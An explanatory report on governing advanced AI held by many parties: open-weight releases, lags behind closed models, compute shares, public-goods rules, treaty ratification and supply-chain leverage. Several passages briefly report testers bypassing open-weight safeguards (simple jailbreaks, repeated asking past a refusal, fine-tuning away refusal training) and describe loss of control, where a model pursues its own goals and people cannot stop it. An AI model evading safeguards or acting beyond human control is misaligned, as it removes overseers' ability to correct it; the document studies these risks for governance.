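# Governing advanced AI held by many parties: whose agreement matters and what an agreement must specify

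## How advanced AI comes to be held by many

AI governance is the body of laws, agreements and private rules that constrain how people build and use artificial intelligence. Its hardest part is controlling the most capable systems. Banks, hospitals, police forces, armies and private individuals can now run models about as capable as the best ones on sale a few months earlier, and some of them run copies that the developer cannot take back. Plans for controlling the most capable systems usually assume that a handful of companies train them and keep them on their own machines, so that a government knows which companies to regulate. That assumption still fits how the very strongest models are trained, but it fits how they are used less and less.

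### Developers, deployers, providers and holders

On 23 October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large language model, through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the price, $2 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $10 per million of output, and mentions Moonshot's promise to publish the model's weights by 4 November. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

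Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it is the model's *developer*. A *frontier developer*, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, is one of the few whose models are among the most capable at a given time. Suppose an insurer in Lyon uses Kimi K3.1 Pro to sort claims. The insurer is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, regardless of who trained the model. If it sells an adapted version of the system to other insurers under its own name, it becomes a *provider*, the EU-law term for anyone who places an AI system or model on the market under their own name.

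A *holder* is anyone who can run an advanced model and decide what to do with it. The insurer became a holder in October, when it had only an account with Moonshot, and remained one in November if it downloaded the weights. A student who downloads the same files and tells nobody is also a holder, though not a deployer. From 4 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was an *open-weight model*, meaning that anyone could download its parameters, and Moonshot could no longer withdraw it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code.

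### Routes out of the laboratory

Renting leaves the developer with the most control. The weights stay on machines that it owns or hires, so it can read requests, screen them with classifiers (smaller models that flag dangerous ones), ban a customer, fix a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. In April 2026, Anthropic used this control to give only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic says was the first model able to build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Renting is also the most common form of release. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models in 2025, of which developers released 45 through an API.

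A developer has less control over its model when another company rents the model to customers. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for customers of its own cloud, and OpenAI takes part of the revenue without operating the machines, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Under this arrangement, the cloud company holds some of the power to cut off a customer.

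Some customers will not send their data to anyone else's machines, so a developer can install a private copy of its model in the customer's own data centre. The developer then has only the control the contract gives it, such as limits on use and perhaps a right to inspect or an expiry date. It no longer sees the requests unless the customer agrees to share logs. But it knows who has the copy, whereas no one can be sure who has a model that was released for download.

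Publishing the weights permanently ends nearly all of the developer's control over the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says the developer can no longer monitor use, update safeguards on copies already released, choose who uses the model or withdraw it. Users benefit because their data stays with them, they can adapt the model to their own tasks, and no supplier can alter or retire their copy.

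Developers have their own reasons to give weights away. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights could spread K3 far beyond what Moonshot could serve itself, because other organisations could host the model on their own machines.

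Once developers publish a model, their remaining control over it is the licence, a contract that comes with the files. Some licences permit almost anything, while others set conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement above $20 million, and the Chinese developer Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 calls for a security review above $10 billion. A licence constrains only those who care about being sued, and Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of these terms and that rules requiring users to display a model's name have mostly failed.

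A developer last has real control over an open-weight model just before releasing it. In August 2026 Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The safeguards were still weak. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI had similar results with two other open-weight models. When one of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused a task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by asking a few more times.

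Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, turns one release into many different models. It can greatly improve a model. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to later training, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. Kimi K3.1 Pro is likewise a further-trained Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Anyone else with the weights, good data and enough chips can do the same in a direction the developer never chose. Developers also train models to decline harmful requests, but AISI notes that someone with the weights can often reverse that training easily. By contrast, a developer that offers fine-tuning as a rented service keeps the modified model on its own machines and can test it or refuse to run it.

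In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. This does not require access to the stronger model's weights, so even a company that only rents out its model can have the model's capabilities copied. The company can forbid distillation in its terms and close accounts with suspicious patterns of requests, but it cannot control a model trained on answers that someone has already collected. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) lists distillation and reverse engineering among the reasons why no laboratory's advance stays secret for long.

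Someone who steals a model's weights gets everything they would get by downloading them, and the developer's only recourse is legal action. A developer chooses when to rent out or publish a model, and a distilled copy takes time to train, but a thief could take a model before its release. This matters for policy because theft could eliminate the delay on which the next set of figures depends.

### How long the delay lasts

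Researchers measure the lag between open-weight and closed models by scoring both on the same tests and counting the days since a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases fall in the same range, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025.

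Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual scores are less certain than these figures suggest. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2, but their confidence intervals overlap (148 to 159 and 155 to 166).

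Whether the lag is shrinking depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI's average was three months in October 2025 and has since grown slightly. Cloutier and colleagues instead measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each new kind. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first "reasoning" model, OpenAI's o1-preview, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the study treats as the start of the era of AI agents. The time has roughly halved with each era. Both findings can be true, because open-weight developers match each breakthrough sooner while OpenAI and Anthropic keep releasing more advanced models. Between them, the two companies released a model every 51 days on average in the latest era.

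Cyber capability has had more scrutiny than most capabilities because a capable attacker with an unmonitored copy of a model is an obvious danger. AISI tested open-weight models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to attack, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. It estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with a closed model from February 2026 on cyber tasks and with one from December 2025 overall.

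*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind that figure as 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4 from March, and 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Claude Mythos Preview, both from April. They advise caution because some scores come from only a few tests.

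The newest result, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), reports that Moonshot's Kimi matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones, though neither model completed the hardest. Kimi's weights were published five months after June. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has stayed broadly the same, while the attack capability available to everyone has risen.

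All these figures probably overstate how well open-weight models do everyday work. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can train on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks. Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, but they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their work. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch's staff gave six models 11 tasks drawn from their own jobs, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. The true lag may also be longer because the figures measure it from when a closed model goes on sale, and its developer may have had the capability in private for some time before then. However, AISI may have slightly underrated the open-weight models it tested, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

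### Who has the computing power

Weights are of little use without *compute*, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the processing those chips supply. At one byte per parameter, the three trillion parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about three terabytes of memory, far more than any home computer has. If the frontier developers used nearly all the world's AI chips, publishing weights would not spread capability in practice.

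Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five best-resourced developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories within Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimate counts chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip. OpenAI had disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power, which converts to about 1.7 million H100s, and its reported spending on cloud services implies a similar number. The evidence for Anthropic, chiefly an internal OpenAI memo and reported cloud bills, points to a million or more. Known data centres suggest 600,000 to 700,000 for xAI. Together the three had fewer than 4 million.

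The world total is the less certain part of the calculation, because chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then but data centres take time to install them. A delay of one quarter leaves about 16 million in operation, and two quarters about 12 million. On those assumptions, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had 20% to 30% of the total, plus up to 5% for the clouds that run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI guesses that their frontier laboratories use half of that, or about 15% of the world total. If each share is at the top of its range, together they come to about half of the world total, which is why the finding is only probable.

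Much of the remaining compute runs systems such as those that choose advertisements and videos, but a substantial amount runs open-weight language models. Fireworks, which hosts such models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Stanford HAI reports that uploads to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, have tripled since 2023.

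### The case that AI remains in few hands

Few developers build frontier models, and Stanford HAI finds that development is becoming more concentrated. Companies produced more than 90% of the notable models of 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of them. Developers disclose the least about the most capable models.

The two leading laboratories are also pulling ahead in compute. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total tripled each year, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's probably grew faster than OpenAI's. Anthropic has since agreed to rent an entire data centre, with some 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its rival xAI. If two companies with a fifth of the world's compute kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have two fifths after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Epoch offers this as an illustration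 and warns that the record is too short to establish a firm trend. Growth at that pace would also run into limits on chip production and investment.

Money and users may also widen the lead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could come to dominate by training directly on feedback from their users, and predicts that demand for open-weight models will come from repetitive automation.

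This is consistent with the evidence of rapid spread, because a fixed level of capability spreads while the newest level stays scarce. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 as its low and high scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030. Yet in the central scenario, only 11 models released in 2030 would come within a factor of ten of that year's largest training run.

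### What many hold now

An organisation that can afford to buy or rent servers can now run an open-weight model that does many of the coding and office tasks for which companies were paying Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. It can also run one that attacks simulated computer networks about as well as a leading closed model from June. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) showed GLM-5.3 turning published security fixes into working attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) infers from a warning by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that the agencies no longer think anyone can confine such abilities to well-meaning users. The test results support that view for the abilities models had in spring 2026.

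A private individual with a good graphics card has access to only slightly less capable AI. Models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year, according to an August 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

The newest capabilities remain with a few companies and the customers they choose to serve. In October the best closed models scored 171 on Epoch's cyber index against GLM-5.3's 160, and in December Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 368 to 337 on the index that Raschka used. Few organisations have the compute to train such a model or to run very many copies at once. If the lags of three to seven months persist, models that anyone can download will reach the December 2026 frontier between March and July 2027. An agreement among frontier developers alone would then control a given capability for about three to seven months.

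## Working out whose agreement matters

To control a capability for more than a few months, an agreement needs *parties* (states or organisations that accept it) besides the frontier developers. Thousands of companies, agencies and individuals hold advanced models, but most of them could remain *non-parties* without doing much damage. A *necessary party* is a state or organisation whose refusal would by itself defeat the agreement's purpose.

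Under this test, a party's consent is needed if the agreement would fail without that party, even if everyone else joined and responded to its absence as well as they could. If the others can do the missing party's share or compel it to comply, they do not need its consent. For example, a government that joins a treaty can pass a law that binds its companies without their consent. Companies may still escape by moving their work to countries with laxer rules, which Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, call "regulatory flight".

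Whose agreement matters depends on what the agreement is for. Suppose that in October 2026 governments had wanted to keep Kimi K3.1 Pro's abilities from the public. Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights, so its refusal would have defeated the plan unless China's government stopped it. A few weeks later, Moonshot's consent would not have helped, because anyone could get a copy. If the governments had instead wanted hospitals to check AI diagnoses before acting on them, Moonshot's agreement would hardly have mattered, and a hospital that refused would have endangered only its own patients.

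An arrangement that reduces one catastrophic risk can leave another untouched. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rated four possible futures on four risks. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. They judge that if the US government took over frontier AI and raced ahead, the risk of misuse would be low because few people would hold the best models, but the risks of war, lasting authoritarian rule and humans losing control of the AI would be high. These ratings are judgements, but they illustrate why the risk must be specified before working out whose agreement matters.

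### Weakest link, best shot and sum of efforts

Economists face a similar problem with public goods, such as a stable climate, which people enjoy whether or not they helped to provide them. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that the result depends on how individual efforts combine. Suppose that three laboratories put 9, 8 and 2 units of effort into preventing an accident. If protection is the *sum of efforts*, the world gets 19 units of protection. If it depends on the *weakest link*, the world gets only the 2 units from the worst performer. If one success is enough, the world gets the 9 units from the *best shot*.

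If the third laboratory refuses to do anything, the sum of efforts is 17, the weakest link is 0 and the best shot is 9. Every member of a weakest-link agreement is therefore necessary, while a best-shot agreement can lose any member whose job another could do. When efforts are summed, whether a member is necessary depends on its size. If an agreement must eliminate 70% of a pollutant, a country that emits 40% of it is necessary and a country that emits 2% is not, although twenty countries that each emit 2% could together defeat the agreement by refusing to take part.

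The economist Scott Barrett gives real examples in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem, because the disease could spread again from the last country that had it. The campaign used about $100 million of international assistance and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, yet it nearly failed because governments gave so little. Some countries that still had smallpox were too poor to eliminate it alone, so others had to help. Developing the polio vaccines was a best-shot problem. An American charity paid for the research, and doctors used the results worldwide. Protecting the ozone layer depends on the sum of efforts, because it does not matter which country cuts its emissions.

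These rules also affect how hard people try. Hirshleifer concluded that voluntary effort falls short by the least under the weakest-link rule, where no one can make up for a shirker, and by the most under best shot, where everyone can wait for someone else. Harrison and Hirshleifer found support for this in laboratory experiments where players chose their contributions in turn (*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*).

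That is less encouraging for AI if people don't know how much effort is enough. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, ran experiments in which a group had to reach a target without knowing exactly what it was. The uncertainty did the most harm under the weakest-link rule. People negotiating an AI agreement would have the same difficulty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose limits on the scale of training, but acknowledge that nobody knows what scale would produce particularly dangerous abilities.

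### Which rule fits which AI risk

*Loss of control during training* means that a developer creates a model that pursues its own goals and that people cannot stop. If such a model could do worldwide damage, prevention is a weakest-link problem, because it depends on the least careful of the few organisations with enough compute to train one. A careful laboratory in California gives no protection against a careless one in Shanghai, or vice versa. An agreement on prevention does not need to include hospitals or police forces that only use finished models. Research into controlling such models is partly a best-shot problem, since one laboratory's discovery could help all the others, but every frontier developer would still have to apply it. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety research also makes models more capable, which gives rivals a reason not to share it.

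*Misuse by private actors* has two stages. Keeping a dangerous ability away from the public is a weakest-link problem among developers, because any one of them could publish the weights or let a thief copy them. Once the weights are out, preventing misuse by agreement would require restraint from everyone who has a copy. No negotiator can identify all of these people, so protection has to come from policing and better defences. Finding a software flaw is a best-shot problem, because one finder can warn everyone, but each operator must install the repair. Barrett classes defence against worldwide threats, such as an engineered disease, as a weakest-link problem, because an outbreak anywhere endangers every country. Defence against ordinary fraud is closer to a sum, because each country that suppresses fraud reduces the total.

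*Abuse of state power*, such as a government using AI to track its critics, mostly harms the people that government rules. Each government is therefore a necessary party for protecting its own residents, but one government's refusal does not undo the protection people have elsewhere. The governments most likely to abuse AI are also the least likely to sign, so a treaty could have many members and still fail to cover the worst cases. But if a state used AI to dominate other countries, a single refusal by a major power could defeat the agreement.

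*Accidents in industry* also follow the sum rule. A chemical plant that rejects a safety standard will have more accidents, but the standard still works at other plants, so one that covers nine plants in ten is worth having. The exceptions are systems in which a failure spreads, such as a power grid, and cases where many plants rely on the same faulty model.

### How the number of holders changes the risk

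Weakest-link problems become much harder as holders multiply. Suppose that each holder has a probability *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, and that what happens to one has no bearing on the others. Each avoids disaster with probability 1−*p*, so all *N* of them avoid it with probability (1−*p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one disaster is what remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one disaster is 4.9% with 5 holders and 99.3% with 500. To keep it below 5% with 500 holders, *p* must be about 0.01%, so each holder must be about a hundred times safer. Risk also accumulates over time. Five holders who each run a 1% annual risk for ten years have a 39.5% chance of at least one disaster, the same as 50 holders in a single year. The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the true risk.

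Holders that run the same model may fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a popular model has a serious flaw, and that if it does, each holder has a 10% chance of disaster that year. Each holder's overall risk is still 1%, but the chance of at least one disaster among 500 holders is about 10%, compared with 99.3% if their risks were independent. The average is five disasters a year either way, but if the flaw exists, about 50 holders have disasters in the same year. Shared flaws make the developer more important than any single user, because it can repair the model for everyone who rents it, though not for those who have downloaded it.

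Holders also differ in what they can do. If five frontier developers each have a 1% risk of causing a disaster and 495 other holders each have a 0.001% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 5.4%, nearly all of it from the five. Negotiators should then concentrate on the five. But downloadable models match today's frontier models within months. If those models raised the risk from each of the other 495 to 0.1%, the total would be 42%, and an agreement among the five could remove only a small part of it. Whether the risk would rise that much depends on what defenders do in the meantime, such as repairing the flaws that the new models can exploit.

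### When well-meaning holders disagree

A disaster can happen even when everyone involved is well-meaning and careful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which everyone wants what is best for the world and any member can take some irreversible step alone. Each member estimates the value of the step and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, one member who mistakenly estimates its value as positive is enough to cause the harm. Larger groups are more likely to contain such a member, which is the *unilateralist's curse*.

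In their model, each estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single person wrongly acts 16% of the time. The chance that someone acts rises to about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty. Publishing the weights of a dangerous AI model fits this pattern well, because one developer can publish even if nineteen others decide against it.

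One remedy is for each person to demand stronger evidence before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each member of a group of four should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds one standard deviation of the estimate's error, rather than whenever it exceeds zero. Setting this threshold requires knowing roughly how many others could act, which developers often do not know. An earlier version of their paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), suggests deferring to laws or institutions that decide for the group. It gives the example of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for information that could help someone make biological weapons.

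*The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone. The model partly supports this view, because a larger group is also more likely to include someone who will take a beneficial step that others wrongly reject. Restraint would therefore forgo benefits if most disputed releases would do good. The model also assumes that developers make errors independently, but those who rely on the same safety tests may all make the same mistake. On the other hand, it leaves out self-interest, and developers such as Moonshot have commercial reasons to publish.

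The curse also works in reverse. If a project needs everyone's consent, one overly pessimistic member can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that cannot take effect until every signatory ratifies it, or formally consents to be bound by it.

### How treaties name their necessary parties

A treaty's *entry-into-force* rule shows whose consent its negotiators consider essential. It states how many ratifications, or whose, the treaty needs before it binds anyone. According to UNEP's *Article 16*, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals needed at least 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of those chemicals. The rule named no country, and only a country with more than a third of that consumption could have blocked the treaty alone.

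The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date it allowed. Barrett credits it with removing almost 100 harmful chemicals from use and putting the ozone layer on course to recover. He cites a 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that, by 2100, the ozone layer would shrink by 50% without controls, 49% if only the United States obeyed the protocol, and 1.2% under the full agreement. Because of the two-thirds rule, early members knew they would not be acting almost alone. Trade restrictions on non-parties and payments to developing countries then helped to bring in the rest. The economics were also unusually favourable, since the benefits to the United States of complying, even alone, were 65 times the cost.

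A treaty can meet its conditions for taking effect and still lack a necessary party. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took effect after Russia ratified it, although the United States had refused to. Barrett concludes that the protocol could not meaningfully reduce greenhouse gas concentrations without the United States.

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty went further and listed 44 states that must all ratify it before it can take effect. Reaching Critical Will's *The comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* explains that these states had nuclear research or power reactors during the negotiations. Nine of the 44 ratifications are still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify,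 according to the CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), but Tonga is not on the list, so its ratification did not bring the treaty closer to taking effect.

The rule is demanding. If each of 44 states had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only about 10%. With five states it would be 77%. In practice the decisions are linked, because some governments wait for others. An article from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes a prediction that China would probably ratify if the United States did.

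Even so, tests have almost stopped. Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, reports that the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom have observed a moratorium since 1992 and that China stopped in 1996. India and Pakistan last tested in 1998 and North Korea in 2017. The treaty may have helped by making tests less acceptable, but nothing obliges the holdouts to keep refraining from tests. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, writes that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. The 44-state rule was also broader than the treaty's purpose required. Egypt's refusal to ratify keeps the treaty from taking effect for any state, even though it would not by itself make any nuclear power test a weapon.

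An AI treaty could follow the Montreal model and take effect once states with two-thirds of the world's AI compute had ratified it. That would suit limits on frontier training, which needs a great deal of compute. It would be less suitable for a ban on publishing dangerous weights, because a developer in a country with little compute could still defeat the ban by publishing them. The treaty could instead require ratification by a list of named states, including every country with such a developer, but each would gain a veto, and the list would soon be out of date.

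### A small core or broad membership

Scher and colleagues propose a draft treaty led by the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The first estimate is close to the lags of three to seven months that researchers measured in 2026, although Chinese developers might progress more slowly without American models to learn from. By these estimates, a one-year pause would need only the two countries. A pause of decades, which Scher and colleagues think might be necessary, would have to cover every country able to continue the work.

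Barrett's work gives a reason to start with only a few countries. When two countries make a deal, each can credibly threaten to stop complying if the other cheats. In a large group, this threat is less believable because abandoning the agreement to punish one cheat also hurts the members that complied. Other countries carried on with Kyoto, for example, after the United States stayed out. With AI, even a threat between two countries is weaker, because a government that fears losing control of advanced AI would endanger itself by resuming development to punish a rival.

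A small core must also deal with outsiders. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that one reckless project in a non-party state could defeat a halt, but argues that a coalition could prevent this by denying outsiders advanced chips. The coalition would need to include places such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, which have crucial makers of chips and chipmaking equipment. The core would then have more than two members, but still far fewer than a global agreement would.

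The two leading powers may not want such an agreement. Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry by treaty because it can regulate at home if it chooses. It also says that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. If that is right, a plan that needs these two countries to agree first cannot begin at present.

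Supporters of broad membership point out that AI could harm people in countries that had no part in building it. Blomquist and colleagues warn that developing countries may see safety rules as a barrier to growth, as many saw emissions limits. Climate negotiators responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties, but different ones. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that if broad membership makes AI safety everyone's responsibility, the few companies and governments with the most power over it may feel less accountable.

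Countries without a frontier developer can still do a great deal to govern how AI is used. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes "middle powers" that cannot regulate how developers create frontier models, but whose markets, regional influence or regulations give them a say in how companies deploy those models. These governments are more useful than the small core for rules on how hospitals, factories and police forces use AI, because they make the law where people use the systems. They could agree on such rules without waiting for the United States and China. The small core is the better place to start for a halt to frontier training, if its members ever become willing, because middle powers could not stop a training run in either country.

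The table applies the necessary-party test to the main kinds of holder, on the assumption that everyone else has joined.

| Holder | What it controls | What its refusal would defeat |
|---|---|---|
| US or Chinese government | The law that binds its frontier developers | A lasting halt to frontier training |
| Government of Taiwan or the Netherlands | Exports by crucial chip or equipment makers | A plan to deny advanced chips to non-parties |
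| Frontier developer | Training, safeguards and release of its newest models | A voluntary halt, but not one that its government can enforce |
| Developer of open-weight models | The decision to publish weights | An effort to keep that capability from the public, unless its government stops publication |
| Cloud company | Access to the compute and models it rents out | A ban on serving a dangerous customer, if that customer can rent from it |
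| Bank, hospital or factory | How it uses AI in its own work | Protection for its own customers, patients or workers |
| Police force | How it uses AI on the people it polices | Protection for those people, unless courts or ministers can compel it |
| Armed forces of a major power | Their own military AI | Mutual limits that rivals will keep only if it does |
| Private individual with downloaded weights | A copy that nobody can withdraw | Any agreement that depends on every holder's restraint |

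## Chip makers, clouds, model suppliers and model hosts

Most of the banks, police forces, students and others that hold an advanced model depend on a few suppliers, which can set terms for all their customers at once. An insurer in Lyon that rents a model, for example, depends on the company that supplies the model, the cloud company whose machines run it and the makers of the chips in those machines. If any of them refuses service, the insurer must find a replacement or stop using the model. A government that wants to bind thousands of holders could not win the consent of every one, but it can start with their suppliers, which are fewer and easier to find.

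### How concentrated supply is

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model extracted which organisations supply, fund or work with which others. Merging duplicate names and dropping organisations that rarely appeared left a network of 4,520 organisations and about 37,000 relationships. Google, Amazon and Nvidia each supplied just over 1,000 others, either directly or through one intermediary. The paper also scores how far "upstream" each organisation is, meaning how close it is to the origin of what flows through the network. The Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC scored highest. US federal agencies, the US military and Uber were near the bottom because they mostly buy.

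The top tenth of companies accounted for 80% of all reported relationships between companies, and for about 85% of those involving chips and computing or AI models. Cen and colleagues also measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the companies' squared shares. One divided by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would be just as concentrated. By this measure, the 740 companies in chips and computing were as concentrated as 18 equal-sized ones, and the 1,204 in AI models were as concentrated as 28.

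These figures count publicly reported relationships, so a contract for a million chips counts the same as one for a hundred. Cen and colleagues expect that shares of revenue would show more concentration. They searched in English and started from 36 model developers, so they probably missed many Chinese suppliers and private deals. They conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures conflict. The top tenth's share has grown since 2023, but so has the equivalent number of equal-sized companies, which points to less concentration.

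The counts also cannot measure how easily a customer could switch suppliers, and a supplier has little leverage over a customer with a good alternative. The best clue is the number of links a company has outside its own cluster of close partners. In chips and computing, Nvidia had 165 such links and its nearest competitor, AMD, had 48. A condition Nvidia imposed would therefore reach many parts of the industry that otherwise have few links to one another.

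### Chips

A chip maker knows who ordered its chips, how many it sent and where, but not what the buyer runs on them. It can refuse further orders but cannot take back delivered chips, so its leverage over a customer depends on how much the customer needs more or newer chips.

Governments attach conditions to these sales through export licences. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* allowed exporters to apply to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The Chinese buyer must check the identity of anyone who uses the chips remotely and limit how it rents them out. The exporter must list remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and five other places. It may send China at most half as many chips of that type as it has shipped to US customers. An independent American laboratory must also test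 samples from each shipment. These conditions can affect Chinese companies that rent only a few of the chips, even if they never deal with the US government.

### Cloud computing

A cloud company knows who pays for an account, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It usually does not look at the customer's data or programs. Unlike a chip maker, it can cut off a customer's access within minutes, because it keeps the machines.

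These powers are of little use if the cloud company does not know who its customer is. Banks handle the same problem with "know your customer" checks. A cloud company that does the same first confirms the customer's legal identity and finds out who owns or controls it. It then checks those names against government lists of barred parties and asks what the customer wants the computing power for. After opening the account, it watches for a change of owner or a sudden jump in use. If something looks wrong, it can demand an explanation, suspend the account or report the customer to the authorities.

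The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Its Bureau of Industry and Security went further with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) had already described such checks as a condition of data centres' access to controlled chips.

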